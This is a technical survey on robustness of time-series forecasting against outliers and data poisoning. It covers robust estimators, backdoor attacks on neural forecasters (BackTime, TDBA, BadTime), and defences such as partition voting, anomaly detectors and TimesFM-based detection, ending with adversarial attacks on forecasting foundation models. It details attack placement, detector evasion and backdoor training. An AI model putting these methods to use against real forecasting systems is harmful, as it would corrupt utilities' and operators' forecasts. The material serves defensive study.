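Least median of squares picks the coefficient whose squared errors have the smallest median. It withstands 50% corruption in simple regression with independent rows, but only 22.1% in the AR(1) model with random outliers. Each outlier in the AR(1) model affects two rows, once as the response and once as the predictor, but this explains only part of the drop, because about 61% of the rows are still clean at 22.1% corruption ($0.779^2 \approx 0.61$).

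The rest comes from wrong coefficients that hide outliers. A coefficient of zero multiplies a false input by zero, so a row in which only the input is false no longer has a huge error. With a coefficient of 1, two neighbouring outliers of the same sign cancel. As $p$ grows, one of these wrong coefficients eventually gives a smaller median than the true coefficient does. Solving Genton and Lucas's equations for very large outliers shows that, among positive true coefficients, this happens last for one of about 0.73, when 0 and 1 both overtake it at $p$ = 22.1%.

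Deepest regression, which for this model is the median of the ratios $v_t / v_{t-1}$, keeps its 50%. A false response makes the ratio enormous, but it is as often negative as positive, so these errors balance in the median. A false input makes the ratio almost zero and drags the median towards zero. For a true coefficient of 0.8 and outliers of unlimited size, the equations give these estimates:

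| Share of false readings | Least squares | Least median of squares | Deepest regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a good forecast. With 5% of the training data corrupted, the method with the lower breakdown point is more accurate. At 25%, deepest regression can still distinguish a coefficient of 0.8 from one of 0.9, but it estimates zero for every coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5.

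The 50% figure also assumes that the false readings have random positions and signs. An attacker who can see the data could place them so that no two are adjacent, and give each one the opposite sign to the reading before it. Each false reading would then corrupt two ratios, making one very negative and the other close to zero. If the true coefficient is positive, both ratios fall below it, and falsifying 25% of the readings is enough to bring the estimate down to zero.

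Work by Ma and Genton, reviewed by Reisen and Fajardo, gives the same 25% limit for estimators of the covariance between readings a fixed distance apart. No such estimator can withstand a larger share of false readings if they fall in the worst positions. The positions matter because each reading belongs to two pairs. Among 100 readings, 25 false ones in a row spoil 26 neighbouring pairs, while 25 with no two adjacent can spoil 50.

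### Deleting the bad readings is not enough

Many robust methods look for suspicious data points and leave them out. If the observations are independent, someone who knew which ones were corrupted could delete them and fit the rest as usual. Yang and Sandberg (2026) prove in *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination* that this generally fails for time series, even when the corrupted positions are known exactly.

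In the five-reading example with the additive outlier, the false reading of 40 is the response in the row that goes from 4 to 40. Deleting that row is the obvious repair, but it makes the estimate worse, lowering it from 0.14 to 0.04, because the remaining row that goes from 40 to 1 also contains the false reading. Deleting that row as well brings the estimate back to exactly 0.5.

Yang and Sandberg address this by deleting a fixed number of further rows after every excluded one. For an AR($d$) model, deleting $d$ further rows is enough for the estimate to approach the true coefficients as the record grows. Their theorem assumes that some other method has already found the bad readings. That method may discard good readings too, but its chance of missing a bad one must go to zero. The theorem also requires that fewer than half of the readings be bad.

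Deleting every row that contains an excluded reading can discard much of the data. Excluding 5% of the readings from an AR(5) model removes up to 30% of the rows, and excluding 1% with a 96-hour window removes up to 97%. If the outlier was a real shock, deleting the later rows that use it as a predictor also discards good evidence, such as the row in which the series goes from 40 to 20.

ARMA models are harder to repair because they have a moving-average part, which makes each value depend on past shocks as well as past values. In the simple case $v_t = \varepsilon_t + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$, nobody observes the shocks, so the fitting procedure reconstructs them one after another from $\hat\varepsilon_t = v_t - 0.5\,\hat\varepsilon_{t-1}$. A reading that is 16 too high causes errors of 16, −8, 4, −2 and so on in the reconstructed shocks. Deleting a fixed number of rows cannot remove all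 these errors, but they shrink quickly, so Yang and Sandberg let the number of deleted rows grow slowly with the length of the record and the size of the outliers.

### Stopping the error from spreading

Another approach keeps the rows but prevents a false reading from affecting later forecasts. A robust filter forecasts each reading from a cleaned version of the past. If the reading is close to the forecast, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, it uses the forecast, or a value between the two, in later calculations. With the readings 8, 4, 40, 1 and 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.5, the filter forecasts 2 for the third reading, replaces 40 with 2, and then correctly forecasts 1 for the fourth.

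The same filter fails when a large jump is a real shock. Given the values 8, 4, 40, 20 and 10, it rejects 40, predicts 1 for the next value, rejects the observed 20 too, and never catches up with the series. Muler and colleagues deal with this by fitting the data twice, once with a limit on how much a large error can affect later ones and once without it. They keep the fit that is better by a robust measure. On a long clean record, their method gives the same result as the fit without the limit, so the protection does not bias the estimate.

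The test used simulated AR(1) series of 200 values with a coefficient of 0.5. Every tenth value was an additive outlier of size 4 or 6. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated coefficient over 500 series.

| Method | No outliers | Size 4 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Robust loss without the limit | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Detecting and correcting outliers | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
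| Robust filter | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Muler and colleagues' method | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

A robust loss limits the influence of each large error, but it barely helped while errors could still spread. Outlier detection did poorly because similar outliers can mask one another. The table shows results for a fairly sensitive detector, and a stricter threshold did no better than maximum likelihood. Muler and colleagues' method had more trouble with the smaller outliers, which are harder to tell from ordinary noise, so an attacker who knew the method would prefer moderate changes to large ones.

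Some robust estimators that resist additive outliers in AR models fail in general ARMA models, as Fasen-Hartmann and Kimmig (2018) point out in *Robust estimation of stationary continuous-time ARMA models via indirect inference*. They estimate the ARMA model indirectly, by fitting a simple AR model to the data with a robust method and then searching for ARMA parameters whose simulated, outlier-free series lead to the same AR fit. Their version of this approach is for continuous-time processes.

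### A guarantee for many false readings

Most older robust estimators for time series either take too long to compute or have no error bound for a finite record. Bhatia and colleagues give a fast algorithm with such a bound for AR(d) models with additive outliers. It keeps every row and looks for a list of corrections $b$, one for each response, most of which should be zero.

In each round, the algorithm subtracts the current corrections from the responses $y$, fits the model by least squares, and adds the remaining errors to the corrections. It then keeps only the $k$ blocks of $d$ neighbouring rows with the largest corrections and sets the rest to zero:

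$$b \leftarrow \text{keep}_k\big(b + (I - P)(y - b)\big) .$$

The matrix $P$ turns a list of responses into their least-squares fit, so $(I - P)(y - b)$ is the part of $y - b$ that the model can't explain. The algorithm works in blocks because a false reading corrupts the $d + 1$ neighbouring rows that contain it, and these always lie within two adjacent blocks.

In the five-reading example, the ideal corrections are 38 for the row that goes from 4 to 40 and −19 for the row that goes from 40 to 1. After subtracting them, the rows go from 4 to 2 and from 40 to 20. The false 40 remains as an input, but its row is now consistent with the true coefficient. To stop such inputs from dominating the fit, the algorithm first clips every reading to a range proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the length of the record and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

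The theorem says that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the record grows, provided that the number of false readings is at most a constant times

$$\frac{m}{M + M'} \cdot \frac{n}{d \log n} .$$

Here $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest values of the series' spectral density, which describes how its variance is spread across frequencies. $M'$ is a similar maximum for the vectors of $d$ consecutive values. For regression with independent rows and clean inputs, the same paper proves that a closely related algorithm tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted responses.

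With $d = 5$, the term $n/(d \log n)$ is 217 for 10,000 readings, or 2.2% of the record, and about 14,500 for a million readings, or 1.4%. The tolerated share shrinks slowly as the record grows. These percentages are not usable limits, because the theorem does not specify the constant. In the independent case, the tolerated share is constant, but it is only one response in 10,000. We can use the two theorems to compare how tolerance changes with the length of the record and the number of inputs.

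Bhatia and colleagues also ran simulations in which readings at random positions were 10 to 20 units too high. Their algorithm recovered the weights better than least squares or either of two methods that treat each row separately.

### Is dependence to blame, or the false inputs?

Moving from independent regression to a time series makes the rows dependent and puts false values in the inputs as well as the responses. The bound lets us separate these two effects.

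Dependence enters through the ratio $m/(M + M')$. For an AR(1) model with a positive coefficient $w$, it equals

$$\frac{m}{M + M'} = \frac12 \left(\frac{1-w}{1+w}\right)^2 .$$

The guaranteed tolerance is 9 times smaller at $w = 0.5$ and 361 times smaller at $w = 0.9$ than for a series with no dependence. Both factors stay the same however long the series is.

The $d \log n$ comes from the false inputs. Each false reading spoils a whole block of rows, which contributes the $d$, and the false values that remain in the inputs after clipping contribute the $\log n$. If the rows were dependent but all the inputs were clean, Bhatia and colleagues' intermediate bounds would allow a constant share of bad rows, at least in the first stage of their proof. So in this analysis dependence lowers the constant, while false inputs make the tolerated share fall as the record grows. False inputs can also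 limit the tolerance when rows are independent. In earlier work on regression with independent rows, which the paper mentions, letting the attacker alter the inputs limited the tolerance to about $n/\sqrt{d}$ rows.

The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so some methods might withstand a larger number of false readings.

Its most important assumption for security is that the positions of the false readings do not depend on the data. The attacker can choose any values, but cannot pick the hours when ordinary noise already pushes the estimate in the desired direction. An earlier algorithm for independent regression allowed for an attacker who adapts to the data, but its error bound stays proportional to the noise no matter how long the record is.

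### How much is a dependent record worth?

Dependence can also make a clean record less informative, as with the 500 forecasting windows that were worth only 26 independent ones. If neighbouring values of an AR(1) series have correlation $\rho$, and each value has variance $s^2$, the variance of the mean of a long record is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho^k\Big) = \frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} .$$

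With $\rho = 0.9$, the last factor is again 19, so 10,000 readings give an estimate of the mean only as precise as about 526 independent readings would.

The extra uncertainty makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose the series has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker raises 1% of the 10,000 readings by 4, which raises the mean by 0.04. If the readings are independent, that shift is four standard errors, and anyone comparing the mean with an expected value would notice it. With $\rho = 0.9$, the same shift is less than one standard error.

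But the loss depends on what we want to estimate, because a dependent series contains less information about its average and more about its own dynamics. For the coefficient itself, the theory that Muler and colleagues give implies a large-sample variance of $(1-\theta^2)/n$. With 10,000 readings, the standard error falls from 0.010 when the true coefficient is zero to 0.004 when it is 0.9.

To prove general results, theorists often assume mixing, which means that readings far enough apart are almost independent. In an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9, the correlation between readings 100 steps apart is about 0.00003. A technique called blocking uses mixing to extend proofs for independent data to dependent data. Suppose an analyst cuts 10,000 readings from this series into 100 blocks of 100 and keeps every other block. If the noise is normal, replacing the 50 remaining blocks with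 independent ones changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.0004. A theorem for 50 independent examples then applies to the blocks almost unchanged.

Mixing is an assumption about the process that produced the data, and an attacker's changes need not satisfy it. Scattering outliers at random leaves the series mixing. But an attacker could toss a coin once and, depending on the result, add 0.1 to every reading or subtract it. Even distant blocks would then share the same error, and a longer record would not average it out.

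One way to protect an average against outliers is to split the record into blocks and take the median of the block means, but a single huge false reading can corrupt a whole block. If 10,000 readings are split into 50 blocks, an attacker can control the result by placing one such reading in each of 25 blocks, which is 0.25% of the record. Longer blocks are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them, so the attacker needs fewer false readings. Clipping removes most of this danger. If every reading has to lie between −5 and 5, a single false one can move the mean of 100 readings by at most 0.1.

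Blocking proofs also usually assume a stable distribution, and outliers can hide a change in it. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (Song, 2026) gives an example with 500 independent values whose variance doubles halfway through. A standard test detected the change in 99.9% of simulations. When about 1% of the values were moved 5 units further from zero, the detection rate fell to 69.8%. Capping the squared values brought it back to 99.6%. Song extends the idea to series whose variance depends on their own past, as in models of financial volatility. An attacker who hides a change in this way could leave a forecaster training on data from before the change.

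### When dependence helps the defender

When observations are dependent, neighbouring readings can reveal a false one. In an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9 and noise of standard deviation 1, the values have a standard deviation of 2.3. A reading that is 3 units too high is unremarkable on its own, because the error is only 1.3 standard deviations. But someone who knows the coefficient can predict a reading from the values on either side of it with a standard error of 0.74, so the same error is about four standard errors. If the data were independent with the same spread, the neighbours would not help predict the reading. An attacker can weaken this check by altering the neighbours too, but that requires more false readings.

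Attackers who can only shock the process face a further difficulty, because all the inputs in the training data are then true values. An estimator can then sometimes recover the coefficient exactly even if most rows contain a shock. Suppose again that each value is half the previous one, with no ordinary noise, and that shocks of +6, −3 and +19 hit the first three steps. The readings are 8, 10, 2, 20, 10 and 5. Three of the five rows contain a shock, and least squares gives a coefficient of 0.58. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors gives exactly 0.5.

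This works whenever the shocked rows don't pull too hard in one direction. If $b_t$ is the shock in row $t$, the condition is

$$\Big|\sum_{\text{shocked}} \operatorname{sign}(b_t)\, v_{t-1}\Big| \;<\; \sum_{\text{unshocked}} |v_{t-1}| .$$

In the example, the left side is $|8 - 10 + 2| = 0$ and the right side is $20 + 10 = 30$. If the shocked rows have larger inputs in total than the other rows, an attacker who sees the readings can break the condition by giving each shock the same sign as the value before it. Ordinary noise also rules out exact recovery, though the estimate may still be good.

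One false reading distorts this method's estimate far more than three real shocks do. On the earlier additive series (8, 4, 40, 1, 0.5), minimizing absolute errors gives a coefficient of 0.025, because the false 40 is larger than all the other inputs combined.

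## How do poisoning attacks and defences change when inputs and targets come from one series?

Researchers usually describe a poisoning attack by its rate, the share of the training data that the attacker changes. For separate photographs, a rate of 1% means one altered photograph in every hundred. For a series, the rate depends on whether one counts readings or training windows. Suppose a utility trains a forecaster on a year of hourly demand, using 96 hours of readings to predict the next 96, so that each training window covers 192 consecutive readings. An attacker who falsifies every 192nd reading changes 45 of the 8,760 readings, about 0.5%, but puts one false value into each of the 8,569 training windows. The false value is an input in about half of the windows and a target in the rest.

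If the attacker falsified 45 readings in a row instead, the rate per reading would be the same, but only 236 windows, or 2.8%, would contain a false value. To tell how much of a training set an attack affects, we therefore need to know whether its rate is per reading or per window, and where the false readings are.

### One edit changes inputs and targets

Researchers studying classification distinguish attacks that change labels from attacks that change inputs. For example, an attacker can relabel a photograph of a cat without altering the picture. In a series, changing a reading usually changes both inputs and targets, because almost every reading serves as an input in some windows and a target in others. With the settings above, the only exceptions are the first 96 readings of the year, which serve only as inputs, and the last 96, which serve only as targets.

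A backdoor needs a trigger among the inputs and a false outcome among the targets. An attacker who edits a series can write the false outcome directly after the trigger. Suppose the trigger takes up four readings and the false outcome seven, and the forecaster uses 12 readings to predict the next 12. Then 34 training windows contain at least one of the 11 altered readings.

| Windows | Inputs | Targets |
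|---|---|---|
| 12 | True readings only | Some or all of the false values |
| 3 | Start of the trigger | Rest of the trigger, whole outcome |
| 1 | Whole trigger | Whole outcome |
| 6 | Whole trigger, start of the outcome | Rest of the outcome |
| 12 | Some or all of the false values | True readings only |

Only one of the 34 windows is exactly the example the attacker wants. The six in the next row also help, because they teach the model to continue the false outcome once it has begun. The 12 in the first row train the model to predict false values from true readings, which can make its ordinary forecasts worse. Those in the last row teach it that the series returns to its true course after the false outcome. Adding a mislabelled photograph to a training set has none of these side effects.

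### Backdoors in one consistent series

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks forecasters with these window sizes. The attacker can edit the training series but does not control the training, and prepares the attack on a substitute forecaster. The victim cuts the edited series into windows, so each reading has the same value in every window that contains it. After training, the attacker must also write a trigger into the live readings, and can use only past data to choose it.

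The stated poisoning rate is 3% of timestamps in 30% of the variables. But the attack creates 11 false values for each chosen timestamp, so up to 33% of the values in an attacked variable are false, or about 10% of the whole dataset. Overlapping edits would lower these figures. If the edits were evenly spaced, every 24-step window of an attacked variable would contain at least one false value. The attack still worked at a stated rate of 1.5%, or up to 16.5% of the values in an attacked variable.

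The trigger may differ from the last reading before it by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the false outcome may differ from that same reading by at most 0.4. If traffic is building up towards rush hour, the true readings may rise by much more than this over the 11 steps, which last 55 minutes in the traffic data. A false reading can therefore differ from the true reading it replaces by more than the limit.

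Lin and colleagues trained three forecasters (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer) on five datasets. The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over the three forecasters. "Distance to target" is the gap between the forecast and the false outcome the attacker wants, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The random-trigger attack plants the same outcome at randomly chosen times, after a fixed random trigger.

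| Data | Ordinary error, clean training | Ordinary error, BackTime | Distance to target, clean training | Distance to target, random trigger | Distance to target, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 traffic | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 traffic | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 traffic | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
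| ETTm1 transformer | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, the poisoned models hit the attacker's target about as accurately as they forecast real traffic. Much of this effect does not require a carefully designed trigger. On PEMS03, the random trigger achieved three quarters of BackTime's reduction in the distance to the target, and with FEDformer on PEMS04 it did better than BackTime, at 16.67 compared with 25.92. Lin and colleagues scored the cleanly trained models on inputs without a trigger, so the table does not separate the effect of poisoned training from any effect the trigger has on an unpoisoned model.

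Small differences in ordinary error are weak evidence that a backdoor does no harm to normal forecasts, because the error figures are not fully reliable. FEDformer's error on PEMS04 was 28.83 after clean training and 17.95 after training on randomly poisoned data. Poisoning is unlikely to reduce a forecaster's error by 38%, so the clean model was probably trained badly.

BackTime's false outcome always starts immediately after the trigger. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce TDBA, an attack whose trigger depends on the intended delay, so the outcome can start later in the forecast and at different times in different variables. The attacker again edits one consistent series, with full access to the training data and no knowledge of the victim's model. The rates, window sizes and forecasters are the same as for BackTime.

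On weather data, TDBA came within 3.48 of the target on average, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. On three traffic datasets and one electricity transformer dataset, the better of TDBA's two versions reduced the distance by 11% to 30%. The weather result exaggerates the improvement because the test used random delays that differed between variables, and BackTime can learn only one delay at a time. Even a simple method that copies readings from before similar-looking stretches of the series came within 7.39. The TDBA version that came within 3.48 had an ordinary error of 15.63, well above BackTime's 10.69, but the other version came within 3.68 with an ordinary error of 10.81.

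To show why delays matter, Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who causes false traffic forecasts one hour ahead on a main road and two and a half hours ahead near metro stations. Their experiments do not test delays that long, because a seven-step outcome in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes in the traffic data.

### A backdoor in separate windows

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with much more control. The victim sends its data, model architecture and training settings to an outside company, where the attacker runs the training. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure but not the architecture, which the victim could inspect. After the victim deploys the model, the attacker activates the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or an upstream data feed.

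BadTime poisons 10% of the training windows by default, and Xiang and colleagues report that it still works at 1%. It edits each of these windows separately and leaves the neighbouring windows clean, so the same reading can have its true value in one training window and a false value in the next. A single historical record could not contain both values, but an attacker who runs the training can edit the windows directly.

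BadTime's 1% poisoning rate is therefore not comparable with BackTime's 3%. One of the datasets, ETTh1, has a training record of 8,640 hours, which yields 8,449 windows of 192 hours. At 1%, BadTime poisons 85 of them, more than the 45 that could fit in the record without overlapping. Each poisoned window contains a false outcome 52 hours long. An attacker who wrote one such outcome into the series itself would change 243 windows, or 2.9% of the total.

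Xiang and colleagues tested six forecasters on seven datasets, mostly with 96-step forecasts. Averaged over all 42 combinations, the mean absolute distance to the attacker's target was 0.288 with BadTime, 0.673 with BackTime and about 0.72 with no backdoor. The target contains the false outcome for the first 52 steps and the true values for the other 44, so a model that reproduced the false outcome perfectly would still have some error. BadTime raised the ordinary forecast error by only 0.7% on average. It also worked on 720-step forecasts. With TimesNet on ETTh1, it reduced the distance from 0.960 to 0.505, while BackTime reduced it only to 0.857.

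Much of this advantage comes from BadTime's extra control over training. It gives the poisoned data more weight, which an attacker who can only edit a file could not do. When Xiang and colleagues replaced this scheme with a standard backdoor training objective, the distance on ETTh1 rose from 0.312 to 0.561. That closed more than half of the gap with BackTime, whose distance was 0.750.

The victim can try to remove the backdoor after receiving the model. Xiang and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes the parts of the network least active on clean inputs, and fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data. Fine-pruning combines the two. The table shows how much of the backdoor each method removed from TimesNet, as a range over three datasets. A value of 100% would mean that the model's forecast is as far from the attacker's target as that of a model without a backdoor.

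| Defence | 5% of the training data | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 13–34% | 12–34% | 12–34% |
| Fine-tuning | 18–52% | 57–81% | 86–95% |
| Fine-pruning | 21–68% | 48–87% | 62–98% |

Retraining on half of the data removes much of the benefit of outsourcing. The ordinary forecast error does not show whether a defence has worked, because it stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's error in every case. These defences also require the victim to still have the original data, which is a reasonable assumption when the attacker poisons a copy during outsourced training. But a victim of BackTime or TDBA may have no clean copy, since the attacker has altered the record itself, and fine-tuning on that record could reinforce the backdoor.

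### Voting among forecasters

Levine and Feizi's partition defence trains models on separate data and combines their predictions by vote. It works without knowledge of which data are clean. In forecasting, a median replaces the vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) prove in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that whether the median can cross a threshold depends on how many models' predictions fall on each side of it.

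Suppose a utility trains 251 models and sounds an alarm if their median forecast of tomorrow's peak is above 900 megawatts. Today, 185 models forecast a peak below that. The median stays below 900 as long as at least 126 forecasts do, so changing any $185 - 126 = 59$ models cannot trigger the alarm.

Now suppose the utility assigns its training windows to the models at random. With $L = H = 96$, each interior reading appears in 192 windows, and these go to an average of

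$$251\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{250}{251}\right)^{192}\right) \approx 134$$

different models. One false reading affects the training data of more than twice as many models as the median can tolerate, so the guarantee is lost. The attack might still fail, because most of the affected models would see the false reading in only one or two of their windows. But the guarantee has to assume that an attacker fully controls every model whose training data have changed.

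The utility can restore the guarantee by giving each model its own contiguous block of the record and using only windows that lie entirely within a block. Each reading then affects only one model. This requires a much longer record. A year of hourly data divided into 251 blocks gives each model 35 hours, too few for even one 192-hour window. Four-week blocks would require more than 19 years of data and give each model 481 windows. About 28% of all windows would cross a block boundary and go unused.

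The utility could keep those windows by assigning each one to the block in which it starts. A reading would then affect at most two models, and the median would be safe against 29 false readings instead of 59. The utility should set the borders by timestamp, because if it counted rows, an attacker who deleted one row would shift every later border and change the training data of every later model.

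Each model is also trained on only one period. A model trained on four weeks in July has no winter demand in its training data. A year contains 13 four-week periods, so only about 19 of the 251 models would be trained on any given one. On a cold January day, the other 232 would have to extrapolate. Their forecasts might differ so much that the majority of 185 to 66 disappears, or they might agree on a wrong forecast.

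Giving each model two blocks from different seasons would help, and each reading would still reach only one model. With the same 19-year record, each block would be two weeks long and contain 145 windows. Each model would then have 290 windows, 40% fewer than before, because more windows would cross a border between blocks.

How much corruption the median withstands depends on where the corruption falls. A faulty meter could corrupt 59 whole four-week blocks, almost a quarter of the record, without overturning the result. But an attacker could break the guarantee with 60 false readings in 60 different blocks, which is 0.036% of the record. BackTime edits 3% of timestamps. If those edits were spread over the whole record, about 20 would fall in every block, which is far more corruption than this defence can certify.

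A backdoor also reduces the margin through its trigger, which sits in the current lookback window that all 251 models receive. Suppose the trigger alone pushes 20 of the 185 low forecasts above 900 megawatts, even though those 20 models were trained on clean data. Only 165 low forecasts remain, so the median is safe against 39 poisoned models instead of 59.

### Genuine change or manipulation?

Another defence removes suspicious data before training. If clean examples all come from one fixed distribution, readings that don't fit it are evidence of a fault or an attack, but if the series drifts, they may reflect a real change.

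Suppose recorded demand rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day. New houses could cause this, or an attacker could be slowly inflating the meter readings. A filter that compares each reading with last year's average and rejects differences above three standard deviations would start rejecting readings after about 60 days in either case. If the growth is real, the forecaster then loses the readings it needs. A filter that compares each day with the average of the previous seven would find a steady difference of only 0.2 standard deviations, so it would accept the readings even if they were false.

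Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this problem. If genuine growth and manipulation produce the same numbers, a rule that uses only those numbers cannot distinguish them. The utility would need other evidence, such as a second meter, customers' bills or the number of newly connected homes.

Genuine changes in real data can hide an attack. To check their anomaly detectors, Xiang and colleagues shifted short stretches of test data by three standard deviations. On exchange rates, a detector called GDN gave a shifted window a higher anomaly score than a clean one 94% of the time. But when they set its threshold so that 5% of clean windows caused false alarms, it caught only 4.4% of the shifted ones. Slightly more than 5% of the clean windows must have scored higher than nearly all of the shifted ones. Exchange rates can change abruptly for real reasons, which may explain why these clean windows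 scored so high.

Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor was easier to plant at times that a clean model forecasts badly, and BackTime poisons the data at those times. A defender who deletes the periods with the largest forecast errors may remove some of the poison, but will also remove some storms, holidays and price shocks from the data.

How easily BackTime's edits can be detected depends on the data and the setup. Lin and colleagues report that the edits were nearly undetectable. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks an altered stretch as more suspicious than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Two detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the five datasets. Liu and colleagues found values between 0.49 and 0.53 for TDBA with one of the detectors on traffic data. But when Xiang and colleagues retested BackTime with longer windows, both detectors reached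 average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.80 on three of six datasets.

In all of these tests, the detectors learned from clean data. Lin et al. and Liu et al. used the clean test set. A utility that suspects its archive has been poisoned would first have to find a part it can trust.

### Which data does a filter trust?

An early defence for mobile-network traffic also depends on clean data. *Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) puts two neural networks in front of the forecaster, a classifier that decides whether an input history has been altered and a denoiser that tries to repair the altered ones. The attacker could alter some time steps and not others, changing any value by up to 40% of the range of the traffic data.

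The combined system had a mean squared error up to 2.71 times lower on clean data and 2.51 times lower on altered data than two forms of adversarial training, which trains a forecaster directly on altered inputs. Ilbert and colleagues also report that it retained up to 92% of the original forecaster's performance on clean data. Because the parts are trained separately, an operator can improve the classifier or the denoiser without retraining the forecaster.

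The attack that Ilbert and colleagues call poisoning has more in common with evasion. Attackers take a forecaster already trained on normal data and look for changes to its input histories that increase its error. They change each history separately and leave the targets correct. This would be impossible in one consistent record, because a false value in one history is also a target for earlier windows. The defence needs normal histories to train the original forecaster, and the altered examples come from a known attack on that forecaster. An operator whose archive is already poisoned does not have normal and altered histories separated in this way, and a backdoor may look quite different from changes designed to maximize error.

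Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, need much less clean data. They use TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. It can forecast a new series without further training. Their detector compares each new set of sensor readings with TimesFM's forecasts and sounds an alarm if

$$r^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} r > \tau ,$$

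where $r$ is the vector of forecast errors, $\hat\Sigma$ is an estimate of their normal covariance and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. The defender needs a stretch of clean readings to estimate $\hat\Sigma$. Anand and colleagues used 20 time steps in one experiment and 200 in the other. With hourly data, 200 steps are just over eight days, which an operator might be able to check by hand.

The method detects false sensor readings while a system is running, but a utility could also run it over an archive before training. Anand and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring with three sensors and an attacker who replays old readings to hide what the system is doing. The TimesFM detector raised an alarm 20 steps after the attack began and kept raising it. A conventional detector, which had a model of the system, raised an alarm for only three steps. Before the attack, the conventional detector gave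 false alarms at 2.8% of time steps, compared with 0.5% for the TimesFM detector.

They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system and its conventional detector. Such an attacker can calculate the changes that most distort the operator's estimate without noticeably raising the number of alarms. The TimesFM detector caught these attacks too, both on the spring and in a simulated power grid with 34 measurements. It works as a second check partly because the attacker designed the changes to get past the conventional one.

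An attacker who knows about both detectors would have to evade both. In a small test with one sensor and ten trials, Anand and colleagues let the attacker query the TimesFM detector and adjust the attack over 20 rounds. The distortion fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This simple search failed to find a damaging attack, but a longer or better search might succeed.

The result also depends on the calibration data being clean. Suppose the normal forecast errors of one sensor have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds or subtracts 2 at random during calibration. The estimated standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations then rises from 3 to 6.7, and the attacker can later make changes more than twice as large without setting off the alarm.

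Both simulated systems followed fixed rules, so the experiments contain no drift. When the detector raises an alarm, it excludes the suspicious readings from the data it uses for later forecasts. If a real change, such as a new factory, permanently raised demand by more than the threshold allows, the detector would keep forecasting from the old readings and rejecting the new ones, just as a robust filter can lose track of a series after a genuine shock. Under a gradual manipulation, the forecasts may instead follow the false readings, because each accepted reading becomes part of the history for the next forecast.

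## How robust are current forecasting models when tested?

TimesFM, the pretrained forecaster in that last detector, is a time-series foundation model. Developers have published the weights of several such models, so an attacker can practice on an exact copy of a forecaster that a utility uses. In tests from 2025 and 2026, altered inputs caused very large errors in some of these models. The tests give little evidence on whether overlapping windows or feedback made the errors larger.

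### Attacks on six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models on eight datasets, including road traffic, solar power, retail sales and US births. The models took in 128 readings and predicted up to 48 more. The researchers ran projected gradient descent for 300 steps on the four models that allow it. The other two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort readings into discrete bins, which leaves the attacker no useful gradient. The researchers also tested all six with SimBA, which needs only the model's forecasts. It tries a change in a random direction, keeps it if the forecast moves further from the original, and otherwise tries the opposite direction.

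The table shows the increase in absolute error, averaged over the eight datasets and 16 attack budgets.

| Model | Recursive | Gradient attack | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Yes | 3,305% | 224% |
| TimeMoE | Yes | 31% | 77% |
| Chronos | Yes | Not tested | 43% |
| Moirai | No | 92% | 40% |
| UniTS | No | 47% | 7% |
| TabPFN-TS | No | Not tested | 135% |

TimesFM was among the most accurate of the six models on clean data and by far the most vulnerable to the gradient attack. Its clean error on solar power was 36% of the average reading, and the attack raised it 50-fold, to about 18 times the average reading. No solar plant could produce that much power, so capping every forecast at the plant's capacity would remove most of the added error, though an attacker could still push the forecast up to the cap.

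The attack budgets behind these averages are large. On a standardized series, the smallest allows the attacker to change 32 readings by a quarter of a standard deviation each, for an $L_2$ norm of 1.4. The largest allows a change of a full standard deviation to all 128 readings, for a norm of 11.3. Because the limit scales with the variance instead of the standard deviation, results are comparable across datasets only if the data were on similar scales before the attack.

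The gradient attack raised TimeMoE's error by 31%, but SimBA, which uses much less information about the model, raised it by 77%. An attacker with full access can also run SimBA, so the 31% figure understates the damage such an attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to a few specialized subnetworks, disrupts the gradients. If so, the gradient attack's smaller effect has little to do with how sensitive the forecast is. The gradient attack may also understate Chronos's vulnerability, since an attacker might get around its bins by computing gradients on a smooth approximation of the model.

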